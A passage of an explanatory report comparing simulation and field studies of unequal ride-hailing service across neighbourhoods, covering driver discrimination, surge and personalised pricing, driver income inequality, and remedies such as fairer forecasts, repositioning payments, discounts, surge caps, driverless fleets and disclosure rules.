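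Chicago's records do not include riders' race, so the program assigns one. It uses a travel survey to decide whether a trip probably started at home, ended at home or did neither, then draws a race from the population of the home area. For a trip that did neither, it draws from the population of the whole city. Unless drivers are biased, riders of different races at the same corner therefore have the same expected wait, and any racial gap in waits comes from where people live and travel. Chicago suits this method because it is so segregated, with Black residents making up an average of 86% of the population in majority-Black community areas and 10% elsewhere.

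The team then made some drivers refuse every Black customer, and raised the number of such drivers until cancellations matched the gap in Boston. This took about 3.3% of drivers. The true share could be higher, since it would take more drivers to produce the same effect if they discriminated only some of the time. When the same 3.3% also refused Hispanic customers, cancellations on Black customers rose to as much as 10%. Nock and colleagues suspect that these drivers got stuck in neighbourhoods where they would not pick people up, so the program kept offering them riders they refused.

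In the preliminary runs, drivers biased only against Black customers added no more than about three seconds to those customers' average wait. Castillo and Weyl's formula for the distance to the nearest car shows why. With one idle car per square kilometre, the replacement car is 250 metres further away, which takes 25 seconds at the simulated speed of 22 miles an hour. The new match takes another eight seconds, so a refusal adds about 33 seconds. Only one Black customer in 20 is refused, so the average added wait across all Black customers is less than two seconds.

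Simulated drivers refuse at once, but some drivers in Boston accepted the trip and then stayed put or drove away. If each refusal delayed the rider by five minutes, the average wait would rise by about 15 seconds. Cobb and colleagues put the added wait at less than a minute, which is consistent with such delays and is still about a tenth of the gap for taxis.

Where people live mattered far more than driver bias. Even with no biased drivers, Black riders waited about 50% longer than white riders. Carnegie Mellon University explains that Black residents are concentrated on the South Side, far from the busy downtown areas where drivers gather. Cobb and colleagues estimate that closing the gap in waiting times would save time worth $4.2–7.0 million a year.

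The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In the 2023 report the gap was at most 15%, and on one simulated day Black riders did not wait longer. The team was then planning to start drivers from their home postcodes, slow down the rematching and leave out airport trips. The estimate rose from 15% to 50% between versions, so it probably depends heavily on choices like these. The gap also depends on the supply of drivers. On one day in October 2021, raising the reserve from 16 to 23 free drivers per 10 waiting customers narrowed it from 9% to 6%.

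### Simulated riders never give up

In the version of the simulation that Nock and colleagues describe, demand cannot respond to waits or fares. Each customer is based on a real completed trip, appears at the recorded time, and stays until a car comes. The simulation covers the driver and service links within one day but leaves out censored demand, meaning people who wanted a ride but did not complete a trip.

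Riders' same-day reactions to longer waits would change little, since Lyft estimates that a 50% longer wait deters only about 2% of requests. Months of poor service could deter many more people, and the trip records would then already reflect that lost demand. The Center for Neighborhood Technology suspects that this has happened in parts of Chicago, though it adds that cost may matter more to riders. If poor service has reduced recorded demand on the South Side, the simulation starts with too few customers there. It also sends too few idle cars there, because drivers head for the areas with the most recorded pickups. Some of the 50% that the simulation attributes to residential patterns could therefore come from earlier feedback between poor service and low demand.

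Researchers could extend the program to many days by cutting requests wherever waits had been long and then recounting the five busiest areas. But the repositioning rule would make the results erratic, because an area that fell from fifth place to sixth would immediately lose all its repositioning cars, while real drivers change their habits more gradually. A runaway gap between areas might therefore come from the rule alone.

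### Surge against a single price in Houston

Castillo's model, fitted to Uber's records from Houston, also lets fares and demand respond. Riders decide whether to open the app and whether to request a trip. Drivers decide when to start and stop work and where to go when idle. Fares follow the surge algorithm, and pickup times depend on where the free cars are. Castillo then looks for an equilibrium, where everyone's choices fit the fares and waits those choices produce.

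Castillo used records of about half a million trips in central Houston between 16 March and 8 April 2017, when Uber was the only ride-hailing platform in the city. Before that period, Uber did not record riders who opened the app and left without requesting a car. Soon after the period ended, it stopped rounding its surge multiplier, and Castillo needed the rounding because he used it to measure responses to fares, as Cohen, Hahn and colleagues had done. To measure responses to waits, he used small differences in how far the nearest driver happened to be from each rider. Experiments showed how expected prices affect who opens the app and who goes to work.

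Castillo compares surge pricing with uniform pricing, under which Uber chooses one overall price level and fares depend only on a trip's distance and duration. The table gives the effect of surge per $100 of rider spending. Rider surplus is what trips are worth to riders minus their fares and the value of the time they spend waiting. Driver surplus is what drivers earn beyond the least they would have worked for.

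| | October 2020 draft | Published in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rider surplus | +$5.25 | +$3.57 |
| Driver surplus | −$1.81 | −$0.98 |
| Uber's current profit | −$1.77 | −$0.50 |
| Total welfare | +$1.59 | +$2.15 |

The rows do not add up exactly. In the draft, this is because sales tax revenue also changes. In an even earlier draft, from January 2020, Castillo estimated the total gain at $3.53 and riders' gain at $6.97. Riders gained in all three versions, but their gain halved between the first and the last, so the signs of the estimates are more reliable than their sizes. At a fare of roughly $12 a trip, which the October draft implies, the published estimates mean that surge gives riders about 43 cents a trip and costs drivers about 12 cents.

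Castillo traces riders' gains in the draft to three effects. First, surge keeps cars available, which saves time for riders and drivers. Riders value that time more because they travel when they are in a hurry, while drivers value theirs at little more than the minimum wage. Second, surge gives scarce cars to the riders who will pay most, instead of to whoever is nearest. Third, surge allows a lower average fare, because a uniform price has to stay fairly high all week to prevent wild goose chases.

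Drivers lose mainly through that lower average fare. Those who work long hours lose most, especially women.

The draft assumes that Uber would set a uniform price to suit riders, because Uber's actual prices in Houston were well below the most profitable level and almost exactly at the level that maximized rider surplus. Castillo suggests that Uber gave up profit to keep customers. A platform that put current profit first would charge more, which might change the result of the comparison.

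The Egyptian discount experiment left open whether riders' response to a lasting fare difference is above 1, the level at which surge backfired in the two-area example. Castillo found a response below 1 in Houston, even after allowing for people's decisions to open the app, so the Egyptian figure of 2 looks too high for an American city.

### How everyone can gain while a gap remains

According to Castillo, riders at every income level benefit from surge. This finding compares each group with itself under a different pricing rule, not with other groups, so fares and waits can stay unequal, or become more so, even if every group gains.

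In an invented example, riders in the centre and in an outlying district both pay $12 under a uniform price. Each would pay 32 cents to avoid a minute of waiting, the value from Lyft's experiments.

| | Uniform price | Surge pricing | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | $12.00 and 5 minutes, or $13.60 in all | $11.50 and 4 minutes, or $12.78 in all | $0.82 |
| Outlying district | $12.00 and 8 minutes, or $14.56 in all | $11.80 and 7.5 minutes, or $14.20 in all | $0.36 |

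Both districts are better off with surge, but the outlying district's disadvantage grows from 96 cents to $1.42. Drivers and riders who respond to relative conditions would have slightly more reason to favour the centre, and in the long-run feedback loop this wider gap matters more than the gain to both districts.

Castillo inferred where frequent riders lived from their trips and grouped them by the median income of their home census tract, not by where they requested cars. A poor resident who mostly rides home from a downtown job therefore counts in the low-income group, although she requests cars where they are plentiful. Frequent riders took 87.3% of trips. Castillo could not locate the homes of the other riders, who rode only occasionally, and only 53% of their app sessions led to a request, compared with 81% for frequent riders. The area he modelled had 56% of Houston's trips in under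 9% of its land, so the thinly served outskirts are mostly missing. Even inside that area, average pickup times ranged from about four to six minutes.

### Suburbs and downtown in Austin

*What Drives the Efficiency in Ridesharing Markets?* (Al-Chanati and Iyer, 2022) compares parts of a city. It fits a model to RideAustin's trips from October 2016 to May 2017, when Uber and Lyft were absent from Austin. In the model, requests depend on the fare and the wait, and drivers plan ahead when they choose whether to start work, where to search and when to stop. Drivers in Castillo's model follow simpler rules.

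Removing surge raised rider surplus by 4% in the afternoon but cut it by 65% at night, when drivers have the most reason to stay at home and surge fares bring some of them out to work. The suburbs lost disproportionately more than downtown, both without surge and without central matching of riders to drivers. This is surprising, because fewer than 15% of trips had surge fares, and the surges were concentrated downtown at weekends. A likely reason is that drivers who come out for the downtown surge also serve riders elsewhere, and losing a car matters more in a suburb that has few.

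In this city, surge therefore seems to have narrowed the gap between suburbs and centre within an evening. This fits the two-area model, in which surge helps the badly served area if it raises drivers' pay. RideAustin kept a flat 99 cents a ride and passed on the rest, so drivers received the whole surge. When Al-Chanati and Iyer replaced the flat fee with Uber's percentage commission, the pattern was similar but total welfare was lower. They did not test a platform that sets fares and pay separately, as Uber does now.

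They also let the multiplier fall below 1, which gave quiet areas discounts. Riders and drivers both gained, because more people requested cars there and drivers spent less time empty. Such discounts could counter the decline of a quiet district if its residents avoid the service because of cost. If they avoid it because cars are slow to come, a discount alone adds requests without adding enough cars to serve them. The model is of limited use for studying this second case, because RideAustin's data contain only completed rides, not requests that found no driver.

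### One price per trip or one per rider

Surge pricing charges everyone on a street the same fare at the same moment. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes research by Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues on what would happen if a platform charged each rider according to their own preferences. They used data from Liftago, a Prague platform where nearby taxi drivers bid for each trip and the rider chooses among their prices and waiting times. The data cover 1.9 million requests by 114,000 riders between 2016 and 2018, which let the researchers estimate how much each rider minds paying more or waiting longer.

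They then calculated what would happen if Liftago set the prices itself, first charging every rider the same price for a given trip, and then varying the price with the rider's sensitivity to fares and waits.

| | From the auction to one price per trip | From one price to personalised prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform's profit | nearly tripled | +8% |
| Drivers' profit | about −75% | +13% |
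| Rider surplus | about −33% | −2% to −3% |

The larger losses come from ending the auction. Liftago would charge riders more and pay drivers less, and the share of requests that end in a trip would drop from 62.6% to 47.1%. Personalised prices would bring some riders back, but by these figures drivers would still earn less than a third of what they made in the auction. The last column is the relevant one for most Uber and Lyft riders, because the platform already sets their prices.

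The average effect of personalised pricing on riders hides large differences among them. About 62.5% would be better off than with one price per trip. Surplus would nearly triple for riders who mind both fares and waits the most, and roughly halve for those who mind them least. Buchholz and colleagues found that most of the variation in how people trade money against time was between individuals rather than between places or hours, so personalised fares would differ mostly among neighbours.

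The effect on a poor district is hard to predict. Residents on tight budgets would get lower fares, but those without a car or good bus service might look insensitive to price and pay more. Leccese argues that this happened with Chicago's tax. The estimates also rely on past requests, and people who have left the app no longer make any.

A third pricing rule uses no personal data and charges less for a longer wait. It captured most of the extra profit, only about 1%, that Liftago could make by personalising fares on waiting alone. Under this rule, a district with few cars would get lower fares. Whether it kept its cars would depend on drivers' pay, but the calculations assume that drivers never leave. That assumption is reasonable for Liftago, which provided only a small part of drivers' earnings, but according to Microeconomic Insights, drivers on a larger platform would probably go elsewhere.

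### Identical drivers, unequal weeks

A driver can also have a bad week by chance. Bokányi and Hannák (2020), in *Understanding Inequalities in Ride-Hailing Services Through Simulations*, simulated a 40-hour working week on a grid of streets. The drivers were identical, each request went to the nearest free car, and most trips began and ended near the centre. They measured income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything.

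When cars were scarce relative to requests, all drivers were busy and the Gini coefficient of their incomes dropped to 0.01. When requests were few, it was 0.18 with five cars per square kilometre and 0.45 with 25. More cars make incomes less equal because a driver on the outskirts gets a trip only if no other driver is closer, which is less likely when there are many cars.

Most trips in the simulation ran outwards from the centre, so drivers who stayed where they had dropped off their last passenger earned little. Driving back to the centre nearly tripled average income. Each driver who returns leaves one fewer car in the outskirts, so a sensible choice for drivers means longer waits for people who live there. The simulation does not show this effect, because its requests are fixed and the paper reports only drivers' incomes.

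Bokányi and Hannák left surge out of their simulations, arguing that it lowers demand and raises supply, and that their runs already cover many combinations of the two. But they varied demand and supply for the whole city, while surge differs from street to street. Going by their results, fewer requests and more cars would each make drivers' incomes less equal. In the October 2020 draft of the paper, Castillo also found that surge makes drivers' earnings less equal, but because it rewards those who work at busy times.

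The paper suggests that early differences in income could grow into lasting ones, but the simulation has no mechanism for that. The earlier version, *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (Bokányi and Hannák, 2019), acknowledges that luck would even out over enough weeks. A platform's own rules, however, can sustain a gap. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024) found that a leading Asian platform's algorithm favoured drivers who worked long hours, and that these drivers earned 8% more per hour.

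### Amsterdam, day after day

*Ridesourcing platforms thrive on socio-economic inequality* (de Ruijter, Cats and van Lint, 2024) simulates a city like Amsterdam where, unlike in the studies so far, riders learn from earlier waits. Every day, travellers choose between ride-hailing, car, bicycle and public transport, and job seekers decide whether to drive for the platform. Both groups base their choices on what they expect, and each new experience counts for 20% of the next expectation.

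Suppose a traveller expects to wait 5 minutes, requests a car and gets no answer within 10 minutes. The model counts this as a 30-minute wait, so she now expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 minutes and is less likely to choose ride-hailing the next day. The Chicago simulation lacks this long-run link between waits and requests. The program runs until average expectations of waits and income change by less than 1% for five days in a row.

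De Ruijter and colleagues used it to study how inequality in a society affects the platform. They varied the inequality in how much people valued their time and in the lowest wages they would accept, while keeping the averages the same.

| | Gini coefficient 0.25 | Gini coefficient 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ride-hailing's share of trips | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Share of job seekers who drive | 2.4% | 17.0% |
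| Drivers' time spent waiting for a request | 52% | 83% |
| Drivers' average hourly earnings | €12.17 | €5.81 |

More inequality means more people who will pay to save time and more who will drive for low pay. With more cars available, pickups take less than a minute in the most unequal cities, which attracts more riders. Drivers then compete for those riders and earn less. A platform could make this worse by raising its commission. In the right-hand case, an increase from 25% to 35% raised its profit by 36.9%.

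That higher commission cut the number of drivers by 14.8% but demand by only 2.3%, so trips fell by about 0.15% for each 1% fall in drivers. This gives a rough value of 0.15 for β, the power that links trips to cars in the two-area model, and at that value a gap would close quickly. However, the estimate comes from a city with so many idle drivers that losing some hardly lengthens waits. β would be much higher in a district with few cars.

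At the other extreme, with a Gini coefficient below 0.1, nobody in the simulation was willing to drive, mainly because nearly everyone wanted about €25 an hour, far more than driving paid. Feedback also helped to end the service. Drivers had long unpaid trips to each pickup because there were few riders, which lowered their pay further, and the shortage of drivers kept riders away by making waits long.

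de Ruijter and colleagues did not place rich and poor people in different neighbourhoods, and they name this as a matter for later research. Idle drivers in the model stay where they dropped off their last passenger, so neither a heatmap nor a forecast can draw them away from a district. People who haven't used the platform learn about waits from a signal based on the average for the whole system. A newcomer in a badly served district would therefore expect better service than she would get. The researchers recommend studying whether platforms and inequality reinforce each other, which they did not test.

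### What each model could detect about compounding

| Study | What responds | What stays fixed | Ability to detect a growing gap between areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cobb and colleagues, Chicago | Matches, waits, drivers' positions | Requests and the list of busiest areas | None, since demand never changes |
| Castillo, Houston | Fares, requests, waits, drivers' hours and positions | The pricing algorithm's design | Shows where the market settles, not how a gap develops |
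| Al-Chanati and Iyer, Austin | Fares, requests, waits, drivers' hours and positions | Riders' underlying demand | Compares suburbs and centre, but only within a day |
| Buchholz and colleagues, Prague | Fares, requests, drivers' pay | The supply of drivers | None, since drivers cannot leave |
| Bokányi and Hannák, invented city | Matches, drivers' positions and incomes | Requests and the number of drivers | Shows drivers' incomes over one week, without learning |
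| de Ruijter and colleagues, Amsterdam | Waits, earnings, daily choices to ride or drive | Fares within each scenario | Detects growth or collapse for the whole city, not between areas |

A simulation would have to do two things to detect a compounding gap between areas. It would have to let residents of each area remember how well the platform served them, and it would have to send cars where past trips were recorded. The Amsterdam model includes this memory but doesn't divide the city into areas. The Chicago simulation has separate areas and sends cars to the busiest ones, but its riders don't remember past service.

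Fares would also have to adjust between cycles. *Regulating ride-sourcing markets* (2026) also simulates Amsterdam, with two competing platforms that change their fares every 50 days over 2,000 days, while travellers and drivers learn from their own experience, word of mouth and advertising. The simulation has 2,000 travellers and 200 drivers for the whole city, too few to compare many neighbourhoods reliably.

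Researchers could combine these parts, since Chicago publishes its trip data and de Ruijter and colleagues have published their code. They would still need to know how much people cut their use after months of poor service in their own neighbourhood. The only available estimate is a 5–10% fall in spending after one very late trip, and it comes from comparing matched riders, not from an experiment. The gap would probably stabilise if the modellers assumed a weak response and would grow if they assumed a strong enough one, so the result would largely depend on their assumption.

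## Tests of remedies

Remedies for unequal service change the forecast, where drivers go, how the platform matches cars to riders, or what riders pay. Researchers have tested most of them in simulations that replay recorded trips. These simulations can show whether a remedy evens out waits on one day, but not whether people who had given up on the app come back. Most of the field evidence comes from discounts and from drivers' reactions to surge pricing.

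### Forecasts that err more evenly

Guo and colleagues tried to break the spiral they described in New York with a five-step method that changes both the demand forecast and the repositioning that relies on it.

1. Link the zones. Manhattan's 63 taxi zones form a network in which nearby zones have stronger links. The method multiplies each link by a correlation between the two zones' shares of minority and poor residents over five years, and drops weak links.
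2. Train the forecast. A neural network predicts each zone's trips from the last 12 five-minute counts, drawing partly on linked zones. Its training penalises percentage errors that differ between zones and forecasts that are too high.
3. Weight the zones. The method gives the best-connected zone a weight of 0.9 and the least connected a weight of 1.
4. Plan the moves. Every five minutes, a program chooses which idle cars to move, looking half an hour ahead.
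5. Carry out only the moves for the next five minutes, then plan again from the cars' new positions.

The program in step 4 minimises this cost:

cost = empty distance driven + weight × pickup distance + 100 × weight × unserved requests

An unserved request therefore costs 100 in the least connected zone and 90 in the best connected.

The penalty on uneven errors matters because ordinary training gives little weight to quiet zones. If a forecast is one trip too low both in a zone with 2 trips and in a zone with 20, the squared error is the same in each. The penalty uses the error divided by the sum of the forecast and the true count, which is 1/3 in the quiet zone and 1/39 in the busy one.

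Guo and colleagues simulated 26 June 2019 with 2,000 cars. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of waits across zones.

| Forecast | Zone weights | Average wait (seconds) | Spread of waits (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Equal | 89.79 | 22.80 |
| Standard | Fairness | 89.83 | 22.52 |
| Fairer, moderate penalties | Equal | 89.21 | 21.84 |
| Fairer, moderate penalties | Fairness | 89.39 | 21.06 |
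| Fairer, strong penalties | Fairness | 90.44 | 20.62 |
| Perfect knowledge of demand | Fairness | 89.65 | 22.07 |

In the paper's main result, which compares the second and fourth rows, the spread fell by 6.48% and the average wait by 0.49%. Most of the improvement came from the forecast. The strong penalties narrowed the spread further but slightly lengthened the average wait.

The gains are 1.5 seconds in the spread of waits and less than half a second in the average, while quoted waits in Washington differed by almost three minutes between neighbourhoods. Guo and colleagues tried 13 combinations of penalties on the same simulated day and highlighted the best. One of the others left the spread unchanged, so part of the gain may be luck.

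The demographic part of the method is also weaker than it appears, because a correlation compares the pattern of two zones' figures and ignores their level. If one zone is 20% minority and 5% poor every year, and another is 90% minority and 30% poor, their correlation is 1, the same as for two identical zones. The weights may therefore mostly favour zones at the edge of the island, regardless of who lives there.

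The simulation covers the forecast, driver and service links within one day. It assumes that cars always follow instructions and that riders never give up on getting a ride. It also leaves out the Bronx, one of the places where Guo and colleagues saw the spiral. The training measures errors against recorded trips, so it can't correct for censored demand.

### Paying drivers to move

Uber and Lyft can't order a driver to a quiet zone, so a fairer plan works only if drivers accept it. Guo and colleagues recommend bonuses to encourage drivers to do so, citing Lyft's Power Zones, which they describe as underserved areas where drivers earn extra for accepting rides.

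Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, tested how self-interested drivers would respond to paid repositioning offers. They simulated a day of Manhattan taxi demand with 500 drivers. A large language model made each driver's decisions, aiming only to maximise that driver's net income. The platform used either a reactive or an anticipatory policy. The reactive policy sends cars by the shortest routes to zones that have just lost requests. The anticipatory policy forecasts demand and pays for a move only if the expected extra commission exceeds the payment.

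If every driver obeys, the two policies earn the platform the same profit but serve different numbers of people.

| | Reactive | Anticipatory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests served | 57.8% | 51.2% |
| Platform's profit per day | $136,500 | $136,600 |
| Payments to drivers for moving | $15,600 | $3,270 |
| Average driver's net income per day | $592 | $520 |

The reactive policy has an advantage for a badly served district because it responds to failed requests as well as completed trips. It increased the number of passengers served by roughly 3,400 a day, and the extra commission covered almost all of the extra payments.

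Self-interested drivers declined about 80% of the offers when they didn't know how the platform chose where to send cars, and about 25% after reading a plain-language description of the rules. The change reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% under the reactive policy, because many drivers had already been moving to the right places unpaid and now collected the payment. Under the anticipatory policy, profit hardly changed.

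Drivers who used the AI also left quiet zones on their own initiative. Wang and Fielbaum call a zone poor in a given hour if at most 30% of idle drivers there find a trip within 15 minutes. When some drivers used the AI and the rest obeyed the platform, an AI user who left a poor zone under the anticipatory policy earned about $27 more over the next two hours than obedient drivers in the same zone and hour. The market served more passengers in total, but passengers in the zones these drivers left may have waited longer. The paper does not report waits by zone.

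The results describe software agents, whereas human drivers have habits, homes and favourite areas. Wang and Fielbaum cite a field study of how drivers respond to repositioning advice, but it had only 99 drivers. The fault that hid Uber's surge map provides stronger field evidence that drivers follow information about where to go, though it does not show how they would respond to payments for serving poorer districts.

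### Matching riders and drivers more evenly

The platform can also even out waits in how it matches cars to riders. Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *HCRide*, trained a program to pick a nearby driver for each order. The program scores higher for short waits and for waits close to a target for that region and hour. It must also limit the share of orders that send drivers to areas they rarely visit.

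The HCRide study replayed 1.07 million orders from Shenzhen and 214,000 from New York. HCRide cut the average wait by 5.5% in Shenzhen and 7.2% in New York compared with a dispatcher that minimises only current waits. The study's measure of unequal waits between regions fell by 13.4% and 15.1%. Making waits more equal did not lengthen the average wait here, partly because the comparison dispatcher never planned ahead. HCRide's waits were only about 2% shorter than those of the strongest rival program.

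HCRide's target for a fair wait rises with the ratio of passengers to drivers who like to work in the region. Suppose two regions each have 100 passengers an hour, but 50 drivers favour the first and only 10 favour the second. With the same settings for both, the fair wait in the second region is five times as long. If drivers avoid a region because of who lives there, the resulting long waits count as fair.

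Kang and colleagues designed a method to equalise drivers' weekly earnings, which they measured as trip distance minus the distance driven to pick riders up. In their simulation on Manhattan taxi data, the spread of earnings fell from about 47% of the average to 6%, but total earnings fell by 96%. At least four in five drivers must have earned more under the unequal version than the best-paid driver did under the equal one. A target that requires only a small gap, whether in pay or in waits, can be met by making almost everyone worse off.

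A platform can treat drivers fairly with a smaller loss of total reward. In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) study a platform that sets prices and moves taxis together. They prove that if drivers are interchangeable, the platform can choose the plan with the best combination of its own reward and drivers' average reward, then assign the roles without favouring anyone. If one job pays $40 and another $10, assigning them by coin toss gives each of two drivers $25 on average without changing the $50 total. Neighbourhoods aren't interchangeable, because a platform can't swap their locations, so equalising waits between them will usually reduce the total reward.

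### Discounts for disadvantaged areas

A city could act on the link between fares and requests by subsidizing rides. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Ride-Hailing Pricing for Equitable Policy Making*, Saxena, Zhang and Shahabi (2023) estimated the effect of discounting trips that start or end in Chicago's "economically disconnected areas". About a third of the city's residents live in these areas, which have high concentrations of low-income households along with many minority residents or households with limited English.

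| Fares for these areas, January to October 2021 | Trips | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual fares | 5.07 million | |
| $5 off every trip | 6.62 million | +31% |
| Fares estimated only from these areas' own trips | 6.87 million | +36% |
| 42% off every trip | 8.14 million | +61% |

The $5 discount achieves most of what the more elaborate formula does. It would cost about $33 million over the ten months, or $21 for each additional trip, because most of the money would go to trips people would have taken anyway. Residents who already ride would still benefit from the lower fares.

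The trip predictions rest on weak estimates. Saxena and colleagues inferred surge levels from fares, then compared trips just above and below each step in the multiplier, as the study of Uber's rounded fares did. But Uber stopped rounding its multiplier in 2017. Chicago rounds recorded fares to the nearest $2.50, while a step from 1.2 to 1.3 changes a $10 fare by only $1. The city's records also leave out riders who saw a price and declined it. Still, the size of the effect is plausible, since at the American same-day elasticity of −0.55, taking $5 off a $15 fare would raise requests by about 25%.

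The calculation also assumes that there are enough cars for the additional trips, about 5,100 a day under the $5 discount. The Egyptian field experiment showed that cheaper rides lead to new trips, but not whether there would be enough cars if a whole district got the discount. In a district where every car is already in use, a discount only increases the number of people waiting, while the same money paid to drivers as a bonus could bring more cars.

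### Limits on surge

Chen and colleagues found that an operator who must limit the share of users who give up would cut prices under heavy load. In their later simulations, when demand rose sharply but briefly, the operator earned more with this rule than with surge pricing, even though prices were lower during the rush. The rule also worked with three kinds of users whom the operator couldn't tell apart. At each step, the operator assumed the least favourable mix of users that fitted the total queue and the number who had left. The drawback is a longer queue during the rush, and Chen and colleagues say that lasting overload calls for more capacity.

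A legal cap on surge is simpler, and its effect on waits depends on whether cars are scarce. When plenty of cars are idle, the fare is near its standard level and a cap changes nothing. In the hypothetical market with 100 cars and 15-minute trips, cars were scarce, and surge shortened pickups from 15 minutes to 5 by deterring 2 requests a minute. A cap would allow only part of that surge, so it would deter fewer requests and pickups would take longer than 5 minutes.

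| Surge allowed | Requests deterred per minute | Pickup time (minutes) | Trips per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full surge | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Half | 1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| A quarter | 0.5 | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| None | 0 | 15 | 3.2 |

Each tighter cap lengthens the wait. The mildest cap still helps riders on average, because the full surge deterred more people than necessary and riders value the lower fare more than the extra waiting time. Under the tighter caps, the longer wait outweighs the saving.

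The example keeps the number of drivers fixed. If drivers' pay follows the fare, a cap also leads some of them to stop working, and waits get even longer. In the Austin model, removing surge did the most harm at night and in the suburbs. If the platform keeps all the surge revenue, a cap doesn't reduce the number of cars and, in the two-area model, narrows the gap between the areas.

All these estimates come from models, not from a city that imposed a cap. A field test would need data on waits and unfilled requests in each neighbourhood before and after a cap took effect, and a comparison with hours when fares would have been below the cap anyway.

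### Driverless fleets

A company that runs driverless cars decides where each idle car goes. No driver can avoid a district, cancel after seeing a name or turn down an offer to move, so the assumption in Guo and colleagues' simulation that cars go where they are sent becomes realistic. Driverless cars would remove discrimination by drivers, but the Chicago simulation suggests that most of the gap in waiting times would remain.

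Drivers who follow every instruction can also make a bad plan worse. Under Wang and Fielbaum's anticipatory policy, drivers who acted in their own interest served about 10–12% more requests than a fully compliant fleet, because they left places where the plan would have kept them idle. A driverless fleet has nobody to correct its forecast in this way, and it would be just as exposed to censored demand because it also learns from the trips it served.

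The company also chooses its service area. Suppose 90 riders wait 4 minutes and 10 riders in an outlying district wait 14 minutes, for an average of 5 minutes. If the company withdraws from the district, its average wait falls to 4 minutes and the 10 riders disappear from its records. A forecast based on the remaining data would then give the company no reason to return. A regulator would need to compare the service area with a map of the whole city and find out how many people outside it had tried to order a car.

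Cars may also move at different speeds in different parts of the service area. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, simulated driverless fleets on the streets of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco. They divided each trip's travel time by the time it would take on empty roads, then adjusted for trip length and averaged the results by zone. Differences between zones grew as more cars shared the roads, and were larger when trips were grouped by where they began than by where they ended.

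At regular intervals, their remedy picks a limited number of the most delayed cars and finds each a new route that avoids streets where cars have recently been stuck. The table compares it with the coordination method it builds on.

| City | Extra travel time over empty roads, before and after | Change in the difference between origin zones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan | 257% → 181% | −45% |
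| Chicago | 1,463% → 1,436% | −8% |
| San Francisco | 310% → 303% | −3% |

In Chicago, another method made origin zones more equal than this remedy did, but trips took longer on average. Rerouting also took more computing time in Manhattan and San Francisco.

The extreme delays in Chicago come from the test's design, in which every trip starts at the same moment. The study therefore shows how a fleet behaves under severe congestion, not on an ordinary weekday. It covers only the part of the service link after the car sets off, leaving out pickup waits, fares and whether a district is served at all. Hu and colleagues measured differences between places without using residents' race or income.

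### Rules on disclosure and data

The European Union's Platform Work Directive acts mainly on the driver link. Member states had to write it into national law by December 2026. According to Wang and Fielbaum, it requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions, how much each one matters and how a worker's behaviour affects the outcome. These decisions include pay and the pricing of tasks. Platforms need not publish their formulas.

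A driver could use such an explanation to check whether the fare for a trip into a quiet district covers the empty drive back. But simulation shows that disclosure can also change where drivers go, depending on the rule disclosed. Drivers are more likely to go where requests have failed if they know that the rule pays them to, but they have a clearer reason to avoid a district if they learn that it seldom leads to a good next trip.

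New York's disclosure law of November 2025 can help riders learn that a quote is personalised. It doesn't limit the price, and it doesn't directly address higher fares in a neighbourhood where cars are scarce.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a government could go further by limiting how much average waits differ between neighbourhoods, or by setting the zone weights in the platform's repositioning program. Both proposals have practical difficulties. A platform could meet a limit on differences by slowing service in the best-served districts, so the rule would also need a maximum wait. It could also appear to comply because riders with the longest waits cancelled and were left out of the average.

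A city could prevent that by counting unfilled requests along with completed trips. California already requires companies to report unfilled requests, but Lyft submitted implausible figures, so regulators must also check the data.
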